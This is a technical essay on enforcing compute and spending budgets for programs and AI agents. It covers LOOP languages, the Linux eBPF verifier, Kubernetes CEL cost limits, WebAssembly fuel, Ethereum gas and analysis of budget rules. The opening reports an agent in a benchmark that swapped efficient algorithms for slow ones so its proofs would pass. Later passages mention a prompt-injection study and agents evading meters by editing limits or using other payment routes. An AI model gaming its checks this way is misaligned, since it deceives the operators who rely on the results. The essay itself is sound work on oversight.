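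An agent may prove nothing about running time if the operator doesn't ask for it. *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build verified versions of existing software, including a Python library that keeps collections sorted. GPT-5.5 proved 24 of 49 statements about a Lean translation of the library's own code. When it could also write the code, it proved all 49. To do so, it replaced the library's binary search, which finds an item in a list of n items in about log₂ n steps, with a scan through the whole list, and replaced the sorting method with one that takes time proportional to n². The slower code was easier to reason about, and the statements covered only its results, not its running time. Searching a million items could now take a million comparisons instead of about 20, and all the proofs would still be valid.

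## Restricted languages whose programs can all be checked

Any sound analyser for a language like Python must reject some programs that would have stayed within budget. An operator can avoid this by requiring the agent to write in a weaker language, in which a checker can find a time bound for every program. How useful those bounds are depends on how weak the language is.

### Loops with a fixed count

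Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, described the classic example. The variables of their LOOP language hold whole numbers from zero upwards, and it has only five instructions: `X = Y`, `X = X + 1`, `X = 0`, `LOOP X` and `END`. The instructions between `LOOP X` and `END` run as many times as the value that X had when the loop began. Changing X inside the loop does not change the count, so this program doubles X and stops:

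```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

A program without loops always stops, and so does a loop that repeats such a program a fixed number of times. By the same reasoning, every LOOP program stops on every input, however many loops it nests.

LOOP programs can add, multiply, take powers and find the xth prime. In general they compute exactly the *primitive recursive* functions, which include nearly every function that people compute in practice. They also include functions that no computer could ever finish computing:

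```
X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP N
  Y = X
  X = 0
  X = X + 1
  LOOP Y
    LOOP X
      X = X + 1
    END
  END
END
```

The innermost loop doubles X. The loop around it repeats the doubling Y times, starting from X = 1, so X ends up as 2^Y. The outer loop runs N times, using each result as the next Y, so X goes from 1 to 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Suppose the budget is a million steps and each assignment counts as one. With N = 4 the program takes 65,568 steps and stays within the budget. With N = 5 it takes more than 2^65536 steps, a number with 19,729 digits, so the guarantee that it eventually stops is of no use to an operator.

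Meyer and Ritchie also showed how to compute a time bound for any LOOP program from only its length and how deeply its loops are nested. The bound uses a series of functions, each defined by repeatedly applying the one before it. The first, f₁(x), is 2x, f₂(x) is 2^x, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. If a program has k instructions and nests its loops n deep, its running time is at most the result of applying f_n k times, starting with the largest input.

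With one level of loops, the bound is 2^k times the largest input. For a program of ten instructions and inputs up to 1,000, that is about a million steps, which an operator could use. With three levels, the bound is too large to be useful. The program above has twelve instructions and takes six steps when N = 1, but its bound comes from applying f₃ to 1 twelve times. The first four applications give 2, 4, 65,536 and a tower of 65,536 twos.

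Better methods can improve on this for many programs but not for all. Meyer and Ritchie proved that, for programs with three or more levels of loops, no algorithm can always decide whether the running time fits a bound from the level below. A construction like Gajser's shows why. A LOOP program can use two levels of loops to simulate a machine H for x steps. It then sets N to x if H has halted and to 0 if it hasn't, and runs the program above. If H never halts, N is 0 and that last step takes almost no time, but if H halts, the running time eventually outgrows every bound from the second level.

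Meyer and Ritchie knew that their bounds had little practical value. They remarked that a program needing a bound as large as f₇ might as well contain an infinite loop, since on any input above two it would still be running after the Milky Way was gone.

### Deciding polynomial growth

Growth questions become decidable if the language is weaker still, as they did for one-tape machines. In *Linear, Polynomial or Exponential?* (2008), Amir Ben-Amram, Neil Jones and Lars Kristiansen studied a language whose programs can copy, add and multiply variables, choose arbitrarily between two blocks of code, and repeat a block *at most* X times. It has no subtraction, constants or tests. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides, for every program in this language, whether its running time and the values it computes grow at most polynomially.

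The algorithm tracks how variables feed into one another. If a loop runs up to N times and its body is `X = X + Y`, the final value of X is at most its starting value plus N × Y, which is polynomial. If the body is `X = X + X`, X can double on every turn, so it grows exponentially. The body `X = X + Y; Y = X` also leads to exponential growth, because X and Y are equal after the first turn and every later turn doubles both. Roughly speaking, repeated addition can cause exponential growth when a variable can feed back into itself by two routes at once.

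*Flowchart Programs, Regular Expressions, and Decidability of Polynomial Growth-Rate* (Ben-Amram and Pineles, 2014) extends the method to a class of programs that use jumps instead of nested blocks. *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs* (2019) extends it to compute a polynomial worst-case bound, tight up to constant factors, whenever a polynomial bound exists.

Small additions to the language can make the question much harder. Ben-Amram (2010), in *On Decidable Growth-Rate Properties of Imperative Programs*, allowed programs to reset a variable to zero. The question was still decidable, but it became PSPACE-complete. In 2012 Ben-Amram and Kristiansen found that it becomes undecidable, even for a tiny language, if loops must run *exactly* X times. LOOP programs show what exact counts make possible. This one subtracts 1 from X:

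```
A = 0
LOOP X
  X = A
  A = A + 1
END
```

If X starts at 3, the loop sets it to 0, then 1, then 2, and ends, in effect subtracting 1. If the loop could stop early, X could end as any number from 0 to 3, and the program couldn't rely on the result. A program that can subtract can test whether a variable has reached zero, and from there it can simulate any machine step by step.

To use the 2008 algorithm on ordinary code, one first has to translate the code into the weak language, and some information is lost on the way. Consider this Python loop:

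```
for i in range(n):
    if i < 3:
        x = x + x
```

The Python program doubles x at most three times, so x grows by a factor of at most 8. The weak language has no tests, so the translation has to replace the `if` with an arbitrary choice. The translated program may double x on every turn, and the algorithm correctly reports exponential growth for it. The algorithm is therefore exact for the translated program but sound and incomplete for the Python program. If it reports polynomial growth, the Python program's growth is polynomial, but it may report exponential growth when the Python program has none. A verdict of "polynomial" also gives the operator no number to compare with a budget.

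### A language for polynomial time

In 1992, Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook designed a language that defines exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. It divides the inputs of every function into two kinds, *normal* and *safe*, and uses no clock or explicit polynomials. A recursion may go through a normal input piece by piece, but it may pass its own result on only as a safe input. So a value that one recursion builds can never control how long another one runs.

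Suppose a function `join` copies the text x, one letter at a time, onto the front of the text y. It recurses on x, so x is normal, and y can be safe. Starting with a text of n letters, a program can join the whole text onto a growing result once for each letter. The result is n² letters long, and the rule permits this because the growing result is in the safe position. Joining the result onto itself for each letter would double it every time, reaching 2^n letters if it starts with one. The rule forbids this because the growing result would also be in the normal position, where it controls the recursion inside `join`.

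A checker can enforce the rule by reading a program's text. This doesn't conflict with Asperti's theorem that no algorithm can recognise all the programs that run in polynomial time, because Bellantoni and Cook's language leaves out many of those programs. The language still has at least one program for every polynomial-time function, as the set of clocked programs does.

Some of the programs this language excludes are ordinary. Insertion sort, for example, sorts everything after the first item, then goes through the sorted part to find where the first item belongs. It makes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, but it is not valid in this language because the second recursion goes through the result of the first. The programmer has to find another way to sort. An agent might manage this well enough, but it would have to give up most existing code and libraries and would still get only an asymptotic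 bound.

If a language can do basic arithmetic and all its programs stop, it cannot express its own interpreter. Suppose an interpreter `run(p, x)`, written in the language, returned the result of any program p on input x. Then the language would also contain the program `d(x) = run(x, x) + 1`. Running d on its own code would return `run(d, d) + 1`, which is one more than the result of running d on its own code. Since d always stops, that result would be a number equal to itself plus one, which is impossible.

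An agent confined to LOOP therefore could not write a LOOP program that can run every LOOP program to completion. It could write an interpreter that takes a step limit as an extra input and reports when the limit runs out, because `LOOP FUEL` can count the steps.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux applies a restriction of this kind to programs that users load into its kernel, the core of the operating system. These *eBPF* programs filter network traffic, monitor the system and enforce security rules. A program that never stopped could freeze the machine, so the kernel runs a static checker, the *verifier*, on every program before accepting it. At first the verifier allowed no loops. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* explains that programmers had their compilers repeat the body of a loop as many times as needed, until kernel version 5.3 began to accept loops that the verifier could prove would end.

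The verifier follows every path a program might take and records which values each register could hold. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives simple examples. If a register holds a value from 2 to 6 and the program adds 10, the new range is 12 to 16. If a register holds a value from 5 to 15 and the program tests whether it is more than 10, the verifier follows one path with the range 11 to 15 and another with 5 to 10. It stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already checked. It accepts the program if no path contains an unsafe operation and the whole search stays within a million instructions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, programs from unprivileged users must also be at most 4,096 instructions long.

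The verifier counts every iteration of an ordinary loop against this allowance. Vishwanathan and colleagues tested a loop with three instructions in its body and found that the verifier processed 3K + 13 instructions to check K iterations. It accepted 50,000 iterations but rejected 350,000, which would have required 1,050,013 instructions. Checking a simple loop therefore takes about as much work as running it once, although a single check covers all the values in a register's range. Branches can take far more work to check than to run. In a second test, each random branch doubled the number of paths. The verifier accepted a program with 16 branches, and so 65,536 paths, but exceeded the allowance at 18 branches, although a run would pass through each branch only once.

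Programmers can often avoid a rejection by setting a smaller limit. In an example from eBPF Docs, a program scans a network packet up to a length given in the packet, which could be as much as 65,535. The verifier would follow the loop for every possible length and soon use up its allowance. If the program first caps the length at 100, the check becomes much easier, and scanning the start of a packet is usually enough.

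For longer loops, version 5.17 added a built-in function called `bpf_loop`, which runs a block of code up to 2^23 times, about 8.4 million. The function is certain to stop, so the verifier doesn't have to follow each iteration. Version 6.4 added iterators, which require the verifier to check only two states however long the loop runs. These features make the checks much faster, but they also mean that the million-instruction limit no longer bounds the program's running time. Three nested calls to `bpf_loop` allow 2^69 iterations, which would take almost 19,000 years at a billion iterations a second.

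Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023, *Kernel extension verification is untenable*) wrote a program with nested calls to `bpf_loop` that the verifier accepted, and kept it running on a real kernel for 800 seconds. They calculated that deeper nesting, combined with a feature that lets one eBPF program start another, would keep it running for millions of years. The verifier had correctly established that the program stops, as every LOOP program does.

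*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) proposes extending the same trade-off to ordinary loops. The analysis first works out how each register changes with each pass through the loop. If i starts at 0 and rises by 1 while it is below 1,000, the verifier can check the loop body once for the whole range 0 to 999, and needs two visits instead of a thousand. In a test set of 6,705 programs, 382 took more than 10,000 instructions to verify, and the new method cut the work by more than half for 89 of those. It also rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts.

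The analysis is faster mostly because it doesn't count turns, so checking a loop of a billion turns could take as little work as checking a loop of ten. It still computes a maximum number of turns for each loop it can handle, by the same reasoning as a ranking function. A verifier could in principle multiply those maximums to bound the program's running time, but Zingerman uses them only to help check the loop.

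#### False rejections and proofs

The verifier also rejects good programs for reasons unrelated to loops. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two consecutive blocks of data into an 800-byte space. The first block takes up u bytes, and the second starts at position u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it can't go past byte 800. The verifier records the second block's starting position and length separately, each as a number from 0 to 800. It doesn't record that they add up to at most 800, so it calculates that the block might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

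Whether a program passes the check can depend on how the compiler translates it. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program of two short functions that fails the check because the unoptimised translation loses information about what kind of value a register holds.

Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an incident in which false rejections disconnected a whole cluster of machines. When one machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs belonging to Cilium, a widely used networking system. The fault lay in how the verifier combines its records of the values a register can hold. One record might show that a register must be exactly 15, while another allows anything from 0 to 15. If the verifier used only the second, it would follow a branch for values up to 10, which the program can never take, and might find an error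 there. They wrote a quick test to detect when the records contradict each other. In 5,563 trials on existing programs, the test never changed a correct verdict, and it made verification about 1.5% slower.

Two recent projects, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF, let the program's author supply a proof when the verifier can't establish something by itself. For the program with two blocks of data, the kernel writes a formula for the case where the program reaches the second write and writes past byte 800. The author sends back a 33-step, 852-byte proof that this case is impossible. Cai and colleagues report that such proofs have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

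The kernel then has to trust the proof checker. BCF's checker is about five thousand lines of C, far longer than the couple of pages Necula had in mind. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. For some kinds of proof step, the checker accepted any stated conclusion without checking it. They showed that an attacker could use the bugs to forge a proof for an unsafe program.

Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid refutations. It also limits its own running time, as a clocked program does. Before reading a proof, it sets time and memory counters in proportion to the length of its input, and it lowers them before each loop iteration and memory request. An attacker who sends a malicious proof can therefore waste only a limited amount of the kernel's time. In tests, Keel accepted every certificate that BCF's checker accepted, except the forged ones, and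 ran 1.3 times as fast overall.

These proofs mostly concern which memory a program touches and don't limit how long it runs. Even a perfect verifier wouldn't be enough, because eBPF programs do much of their work by calling *helpers*, ordinary kernel functions that the verifier doesn't examine. Jia and colleagues counted 40 security-related bugs that developers had fixed in 2021 and 2022, of which 22 were in the verifier and 18 in helpers. After the verifier approves a program, a separate compiler turns it into machine code, and *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on that translation too.

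Solleza and Adam (2025) argue for restricting the source language further, using small languages that are each designed for one kind of task and whose valid programs always pass the verifier. Any error message would then refer to the program as written, so the program's author would not have to work out why the verifier rejected the compiled version.

Other proposals would stop slow programs while they run. In *Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination* (April 2025), Raj proposed a mechanism for this, arguing that the verifier ensures that programs stop but does not limit their total running time. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) drops the verifier's limits on loops and uses a timer that interrupts any program that runs too long. It also describes KFlex, which inserts a point in every loop where the kernel can cancel the program. The Virginia Tech thesis *Exploring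 Static and Dynamic Safety for Safe, Expressive, and Fast Kernel Extensions* (2026) also adds termination to eBPF to guarantee a limit on running time.

### Cost estimates in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, has a checker that directly estimates how much computation its users' validation rules will take. Users write these rules in the *Common Expression Language* (CEL) to define what counts as a valid configuration, for example "the minimum number of copies must not exceed the maximum". The server that manages the whole cluster evaluates the rules, so a slow one could delay everyone using the cluster.

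A CEL program is a single expression. It can go through a list, for example to check that every item satisfies a condition, but it has no open-ended loops. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server measures computation in units that don't depend on its hardware or how busy it is. A simple comparison counts as 1 unit, and writing out a list counts as at least 40. Searching a text for a pattern counts as roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text.

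When someone submits a rule, the server calculates its worst-case cost and, for some types of configuration, refuses the rule if the cost is too high. One of the examples in the documentation checks that two lists have no items in common:

```
self.set1.all(e, !(e in self.set2))
```

A rule that compares each item in one list with every item in another may need up to a million comparisons if both lists can have 1,000 items, but at most 10,000 if both have a declared maximum of 100. Without a declared maximum, the estimate has to allow for very long lists. Google's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) therefore advises rule writers to declare a maximum size for every list, map and string. It adds that a rule usually exceeds the limit on estimated work only if it does quadratic work or worse on something of unlimited size.

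The server still refuses some harmless-looking rules because it estimates that they would exceed the budget. In a conference talk, Red Hat engineer Speed (2024) described fairly simple rules with estimates more than 100 times the budget. According to a Red Hat bug report, the estimator ignored the maximum an author had declared for fields that can hold either a number or text, so it greatly overestimated the compute needed to check them. Developers have since fixed this. Overestimates waste some of the author's time, but an underestimate would let through a rule that uses too much compute.

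In case that happens, the server also counts cost units while it evaluates a rule and stops with an error if the count exceeds a limit. pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024) documents a version of the code from 2024 in which the limit for one evaluation is a million units, or about 0.1 seconds, and the limit for all the rules on one object is ten million, or about a second. The estimate is useful because it finds problems when the author can still fix them, whereas an overrun at run time may block somebody else's request.

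An operator could copy this arrangement for an agent's scripts if the tasks are simple enough. The agent would declare the maximum size of each input, and the checker would use those sizes to estimate the script's compute by multiplying the iteration counts of nested loops. If the estimate exceeded the budget, the agent could declare a smaller size or simplify the script. The system would also have to reject inputs larger than the declared sizes, because the estimate doesn't hold for them. In Kubernetes, the configuration schema that declares the sizes also rejects larger inputs.

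Agent systems already use restricted languages, mostly for the rules that govern agents rather than the programs that agents write. Amazon's AgentCore service uses Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies, to decide which tool calls an agent may make. A policy might permit refunds only if the amount is below $500. Cedar has no loops, so the time to reach a decision is limited by the size of the policies and of the data about the request. This meets the condition in McCann's design that every rule be a test that always terminates. But the guarantee covers only the decision, and Cedar does not stop a permitted tool call from running for a week.

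### AI systems built from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose applying the same idea to AI systems themselves. Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether an AI system always behaves acceptably, so they suggest starting from a finite set of components known to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They also want every system built this way to be certain to halt.

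A standard neural network performs a fixed series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, and adding layers only makes the series longer. A checker can therefore calculate from a given network's design how many operations one pass takes on an input of fixed size, and use that number to certify that the pass stays within a compute budget.

The guarantee fails once the network is run in a loop. A language model produces text one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end, and nothing ensures that it ever will. Developers therefore cut the text off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent adds a second loop around the first, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again, and this loop also needs a limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, or a parameter inside the model that forces it into a final state after enough steps. Either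 method produces a clocked program, whose clock guarantees that it halts.

Even if every program in a language halts, some of the programs' other properties can be undecidable. LOOP programs always halt, but no checker can decide for every LOOP program whether its output is always 1. For example, a LOOP program can take a number x and return 1 if 2x + 4 is the sum of two primes and 0 if it isn't. It always returns 1 only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Melo and colleagues argue that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too, although not necessarily in a practical amount of time. This is wrong in general, but it holds if the input also has a maximum length, as in their worked example, because a checker can then try every input.

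A guarantee that a program will halt is of little use for budgets unless it sets a low limit on the number of steps. Melo and colleagues recommend tractable limits, such as 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. But a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need 38 million years for 2^80 steps.

They also suggest giving the system a goal that includes a penalty for running time, which rises until it outweighs any possible reward for continuing. This would make the system halt only if it actually chooses its actions by that goal, and whether an AI system pursues the goal its designers intended is what they set out to verify. A step counter outside the model works whatever the model's goals are, but it has to count the right steps. If it counts only the turns of an agent's loop, the agent could use a single turn to run Meyer and Ritchie's kind of program with three nested loops and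 N = 5.

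## Counting the cost while the program runs

A meter can hold any program to a budget, including programs that no checker can certify, such as Gajser's trap. The meter only compares the steps taken so far with the limit, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

### Why a monitor can catch an overrun

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and end the run before a forbidden one. Such a rule must judge each run without reference to other runs the program might have made. Any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Rules of this kind are *safety properties*, which require that some bad event never happens.

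"Never take more than B steps" meets all three conditions, because the bad event is step B + 1. "Eventually return an answer" does not, because a program that has not returned one may still do so, however long it has run. "Run in polynomial time" also fails, because it concerns all inputs rather than each individual run.

Schneider also showed that monitors can be combined, so a program that runs under one meter for steps and another for money stays within both limits. A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any looser one, so an operator who wants programs to stop eventually can require them to stop within a million steps. But this limit also cuts off programs that would have stopped a little later.

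### What checkers, monitors and rewriters can enforce

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static checking and rewriting. A static checker can enforce exactly the decidable rules. A monitor can enforce a rule only if some search eventually finds every program that can break it. A *rewriter* changes programs before they run. Its output must always obey the rule, and must be equivalent to the original program if the original already obeyed it. Adding a clock to a program is this kind of rewriting.

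The table applies these definitions to budgets and counts two programs as equivalent if they give the same outputs. "Yes" means the method can enforce the rule on every program without changing the outputs of those that already comply.

| Rule | Static checker | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within 100 steps on every input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop within 3n + 10 steps on every input of length n | No | Yes | Yes, if the clock's own steps don't count |
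| Run in polynomial time | No | No | No |
| Stop on every input | No | No | No |

The first row is an example from Hamlen and his co-authors. Rewriting fails in the third row for the following reason. Suppose a rewriter always produced polynomial-time programs and preserved the results of every program that already ran in polynomial time. We could then write a program m that returns 0 at once on every input except the empty one. On the empty input, m applies the rewriter to its own code, runs the resulting program on the empty input, and returns a different answer from the one that program gave.

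The rewritten program always stops, so this extra work takes a fixed number of steps, and m runs in polynomial time. The rewriter should therefore have preserved m's results, but the two programs give different results on the empty input. The same argument applies to the last row. The argument fails for a bound of 3n + 10 steps, because the extra work can take m over the bound, and the rewriter then does not have to preserve m's results.

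Hamlen and colleagues also found that earlier accounts of monitoring had included rules that no monitor can enforce, because it would detect the violation too late. In their example, a service lends a resource to programs and can't take it back. A program may signal that it has finished with the resource and then use it again. By the time a monitor detects this, the service may have lent the resource to another program. The same problem arises with money. A meter that receives a charge only after the purchase can record an overrun but can't prevent it. To enforce the budget, it needs the price, or at least a maximum price, before the purchase goes through. A token meter likewise needs a maximum length for a model's reply before the model starts generating it.

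### Timers, fuel and gas

#### Operating-system timers

The most common meter is the operating system's timer. A hardware clock interrupts the processor, typically between 100 and 1,000 times a second, and hands control to the kernel. The kernel adds the elapsed time to the program's total and compares that total with the limit. This works for any program without changing its code.

If the interrupts come 250 times a second, a program can overshoot by up to 4 milliseconds, which is four million steps at a billion steps a second. If each interrupt takes 2 microseconds to handle, the overhead is only 0.05% of the processor's time, and the kernel needs regular interrupts anyway to share the processor between programs. Schneider points out that monitoring generally adds little overhead when the events it watches for already hand control to the operating system, but can add a lot if the monitor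 has to act on every instruction.

Linux can limit the processor time a program uses, but a program that sleeps for a week uses almost none, so the operator also needs a limit on elapsed time. The processor-time limit applies to each process separately, so if a program starts a hundred copies of itself, each copy gets the full limit.

Linux can also put processes into a group and cap the group's memory and number of processes. It can give the group a quota of processor time, such as 50 milliseconds in every 100, but this only slows the group down, so over a long enough period the group can still use any amount of processor time.

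Memory is easier to limit than time because a program can get more memory only from the kernel, which can refuse the request or end the program before the total passes the limit.

#### Fuel in WebAssembly

A more precise meter counts instructions. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that browsers and servers use to run untrusted code. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly outside the browser, translates the code into machine instructions and can add extra ones that count execution in units called *fuel*. According to Crabbox, a project that uses this count to measure a workload, most operators consume one unit and some structural ones consume none. Wasmtime also has a setting for how much fuel each operator consumes.

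Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* explains that fuel is deterministic. A program that runs out of fuel will do so at the same place every time it starts with the same amount, unless something else makes it behave differently. This makes failures easy to reproduce.

The added code tests the fuel at the start of every function and every loop iteration. A program can therefore exceed its budget only by the instructions it executes between two tests, usually a short stretch. A long chain of returns is an exception. If 10,000 nested function calls return one after another, and each has 20 instructions left to run, the program executes 200,000 instructions without a test.

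Counting fuel slows programs down, so Wasmtime also offers a faster method based on *epochs*. The host system, which runs the WebAssembly program, increments a shared counter at regular intervals, such as every millisecond. The program only compares this counter with a deadline at the start of each function and each loop iteration.

cfallin (2022), who proposed epochs in *Add epoch-based interruption*, found them about twice as fast as fuel on some workloads, especially those with many branches and loops, such as a JavaScript interpreter. The compiled code of one such interpreter grew from 54 MB to 68 MB with fuel and to 62 MB with epochs. Epochs slow programs by around 10%, according to Wasmtime. They also make interruption nondeterministic, so the same program with the same input might stop at one place on the first run, stop later on the second, and finish on the third.

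Both methods miss some work. Crabbox notes that fuel doesn't count the time the host spends carrying out a program's requests, such as reading a file. An epoch deadline can pass during such a request, but the program won't check the deadline again until the host has finished. If every instruction uses one unit of fuel, filling a gigabyte of memory with a single instruction uses no more than an addition. Counting a multiplication of very long numbers as one step has the same problem. Whoever runs the host can fix this by deducting fuel according to the amount of data.

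#### Ethereum gas

Ethereum is a network of computers that all run the same programs and must agree on the results. If each computer used its own timer, they could stop the same program at different points, so Ethereum charges for every instruction in units called *gas*. Originally, an addition used 3 units and storing a new value used 20,000. Whoever submits a transaction sets a gas limit and pays for the gas it uses. The interpreter deducts the gas for each instruction before running it and stops if too little is left, so a program can't exceed its limit. This adds a subtraction and a comparison to every instruction.

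A gas limit reliably bounds running time only if the gas price of each instruction reflects how long it takes to run. In 2016, attackers filled Ethereum with calls to an instruction that cost 20 units of gas but made computers read from disk. Every transaction stayed within its gas limit, but some blocks of transactions took 20 seconds or more to process. Ethereum's developers then raised the instruction's price to 700 units. Any budget in abstract units has this weakness, including the cost limits in Kubernetes.

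### A stop is not an answer

A metered program, like a clocked one, is sure to stop but may not finish its work. Schneider's example is a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller's program may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can block any other action, but it can't make the program provide the service, and a program that takes the money and stops has not broken the rule.

Deadlines have a similar problem. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program ends. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by ending the program, but then anyone still waiting never gets the resource.

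Stopping a program halfway can be worse than never starting it. The program may have taken money out of one account without paying it into another, or locked a file that other programs need. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor may have to undo a partly completed computation, whereas a static checker rejects the program before it runs. They also show that a monitor that can only end the run can't enforce a rule that the program must do something before it ends, such as unlocking the file, because ending the run too early would break the rule.

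The operator therefore has to reserve part of the budget for a clean shutdown. Suppose the budget is B steps, the program can overshoot by up to o steps before the next test, and the shutdown routine takes at most r steps. The meter has to interrupt the program's ordinary work at B − o − r steps. With a budget of 1,000,000 steps, an overshoot of up to 500 and a shutdown of up to 20,000, that is step 979,500. The shutdown routine also needs a proven bound, but it is usually short and simple enough for a static checker to find one.

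Linux can set two limits on a program's processor time. When the program reaches the lower limit, Linux sends it a signal so that it can save its work, and at the higher limit Linux ends it. Since 2016, an Ethereum program that calls another has been able to pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. If it has 640,000 units of gas left, it keeps at least 10,000 to deal with a failed call.

If a call runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes every change the call made, although the sender still pays for the gas. Ethereum can do this because all the changes are in its own records. If an agent's script has already sent an email or made a bank transfer, a meter that stops the script can't undo it.

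A meter can also pause a program instead of ending it. Wasmtime, for example, can return control to the host, which decides whether the program may continue. An operator could look at the results so far and grant more fuel, though the paused program still occupies memory.

A meter can also refuse a single action that would use too much compute or time and let the program continue, but the refusal may change what an agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows this for security rather than resource use. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks that contained planted malicious instructions, with and without a gate that blocked suspicious actions. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the gate, but five succeeded only with it. Records of unrestricted runs may therefore be a poor guide to how much compute or time an agent will use when some of its actions are refused.

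### What a certificate adds to a meter

A static checker can't always determine whether a program will stay within its budget, but it can check that a meter will work on it, for example by checking that every loop contains a test of the counter. The checker treats the program as a graph, with an arrow from each instruction to every instruction that could come next, and removes the tests. If the remaining graph has no cycles, the program can't run forever without reaching a test. The length of the longest remaining path limits how far the program can overshoot its budget.

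For a program without recursion, this takes time roughly proportional to the length of the code. If functions can call themselves, the checker also needs a limit on how deeply calls can nest, because of the long chains of returns described above.

With such a check, the operator no longer has to trust the tool that inserts the tests, which Schneider notes is otherwise necessary. Hamlen and colleagues use the same idea to classify proof-carrying code. Checking a program together with its proof is static analysis, but a compiler that produces both can insert a run-time test wherever it can't find a proof. That makes the compiler a rewriter, so it can enforce rules that no static checker can enforce on code alone.

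A certificate can also show that the program can't change its own limit. Schneider describes one method, editing the program so that it checks or adjusts each memory address before using it, which keeps it out of the meter's memory. A checker can then confirm that every access is protected this way. WebAssembly makes this easier because its ordinary memory instructions can reach only the program's own data, and Wasmtime keeps the fuel counter elsewhere. In general, the limit must be kept outside anything the agent can edit, including its code, its configuration files and the meter's settings.

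The meter also has to cover every way of using the resource. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending them that its author has identified, and others may be buried deep in the system. A spending limit has the same weakness if it covers only one payment service and the agent can use another.

A certificate can make a meter faster by showing that some tests are unnecessary. Schneider describes prototypes that insert a monitor into a program's code and then remove tests that the surrounding code makes redundant.

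The earlier program that counts pairs of equal items shows how many tests this could remove. Its inner loop runs n − i − 1 times, each taking at most 4 steps. A meter could deduct 4(n − i − 1) steps before the inner loop starts and omit the tests inside it. For a list of 1,000 items, that replaces about 500,000 tests with 1,000.

The deduction covers the worst case, but a turn takes only 3 steps when the two items differ. If the meter never returns the unused steps, it may stop a program that would have finished within its budget. If the bound on the loop is wrong, the program could overrun its budget without reaching a test, so a checker should verify the bound before anyone removes the tests.

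### Budgets with refunds

The rules a meter enforces can also become complicated. An operator might set a daily cap for each recipient, a monthly cap for each department and various exceptions, and want to know whether the rules can ever block anything. A rule that never blocks anything is probably a mistake. Ray proved that an algorithm can always answer this question for one broad class of rules, but that no algorithm can always answer it if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up.

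In the class of programs for which the question has an answer, spending only accumulates. Each test compares a fixed number with one running total, which may include the proposed payment. Suppose the cap is $500 per recipient per day, in whole dollars. A total above $500 can never come back down, so the analyser can treat all such totals as one case. Together with the totals from $0 to $500, that makes 502 cases. Different recipients' totals don't affect one another, so if the cap can ever block a payment, it can do so with a single recipient. Each new day starts a new total, so nothing has to be reset.

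Several caps on shared totals multiply the number of cases. Three caps of $500 give about 127 million combinations. The analyser doesn't have to store them all. Ray proved that it needs only polynomial space, although it may take exponential time.

The question is undecidable if the rules can add to two counters, subtract from them and test whether they are zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. Ray turns any such machine into a set of rules. Each time the agent takes a certain action, the rules carry out one instruction of the machine, and they forbid the action that would make the machine halt. The rules can therefore block something if and only if the machine halts.

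Refunds matter because they can lower the count of what an agent has spent. Suppose an agent with a budget of $500 buys something for $300 and returns it for a full refund. If the budget limits *gross* spending, the agent has $200 left, and the rules stay in the class that can be analysed. If it limits *net* spending, the counter goes back down and the agent has $500 again.

Keeping separate totals for purchases and refunds doesn't avoid the problem. Both totals only increase, but the rule has to compare them, and Ray points out that such comparisons can be as powerful as counters that decrease.

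Ray's result concerns only the analysis of rules in advance, so a meter can still enforce a net budget by checking the current balance before each purchase. A single net balance does not make the analysis undecidable, because machines with one counter are much weaker than machines with two. Even with two balances, the proof needs counters that can grow without limit. If both balances have a maximum, the number of cases is finite, though there may be too many to check.

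An agent may also spend money that it expects to get back. Suppose it has a $500 budget and wants to order two $300 coats in different sizes and return one. Its net spending would end at $300 but first reach $600. A meter that checks each purchase has to block the second coat, because it could not undo the overrun if the agent never returned one. Ray proves a similar result for the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. No gate can enforce that rule without blocking some agents that would have complied, because it has to allow or block each payment before the confirmation can arrive.

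A net budget also doesn't guarantee that the agent stops. An agent that keeps buying a coat and returning it for a full refund never spends more than $300 net and could continue forever. Ethereum refunds gas for clearing stored data, but only after the transaction has ended, so the gas used never goes down while a program is running. An operator who wants refunds to restore an agent's allowance can get the same protection from a second limit that refunds don't affect, such as a maximum number of purchases or steps.

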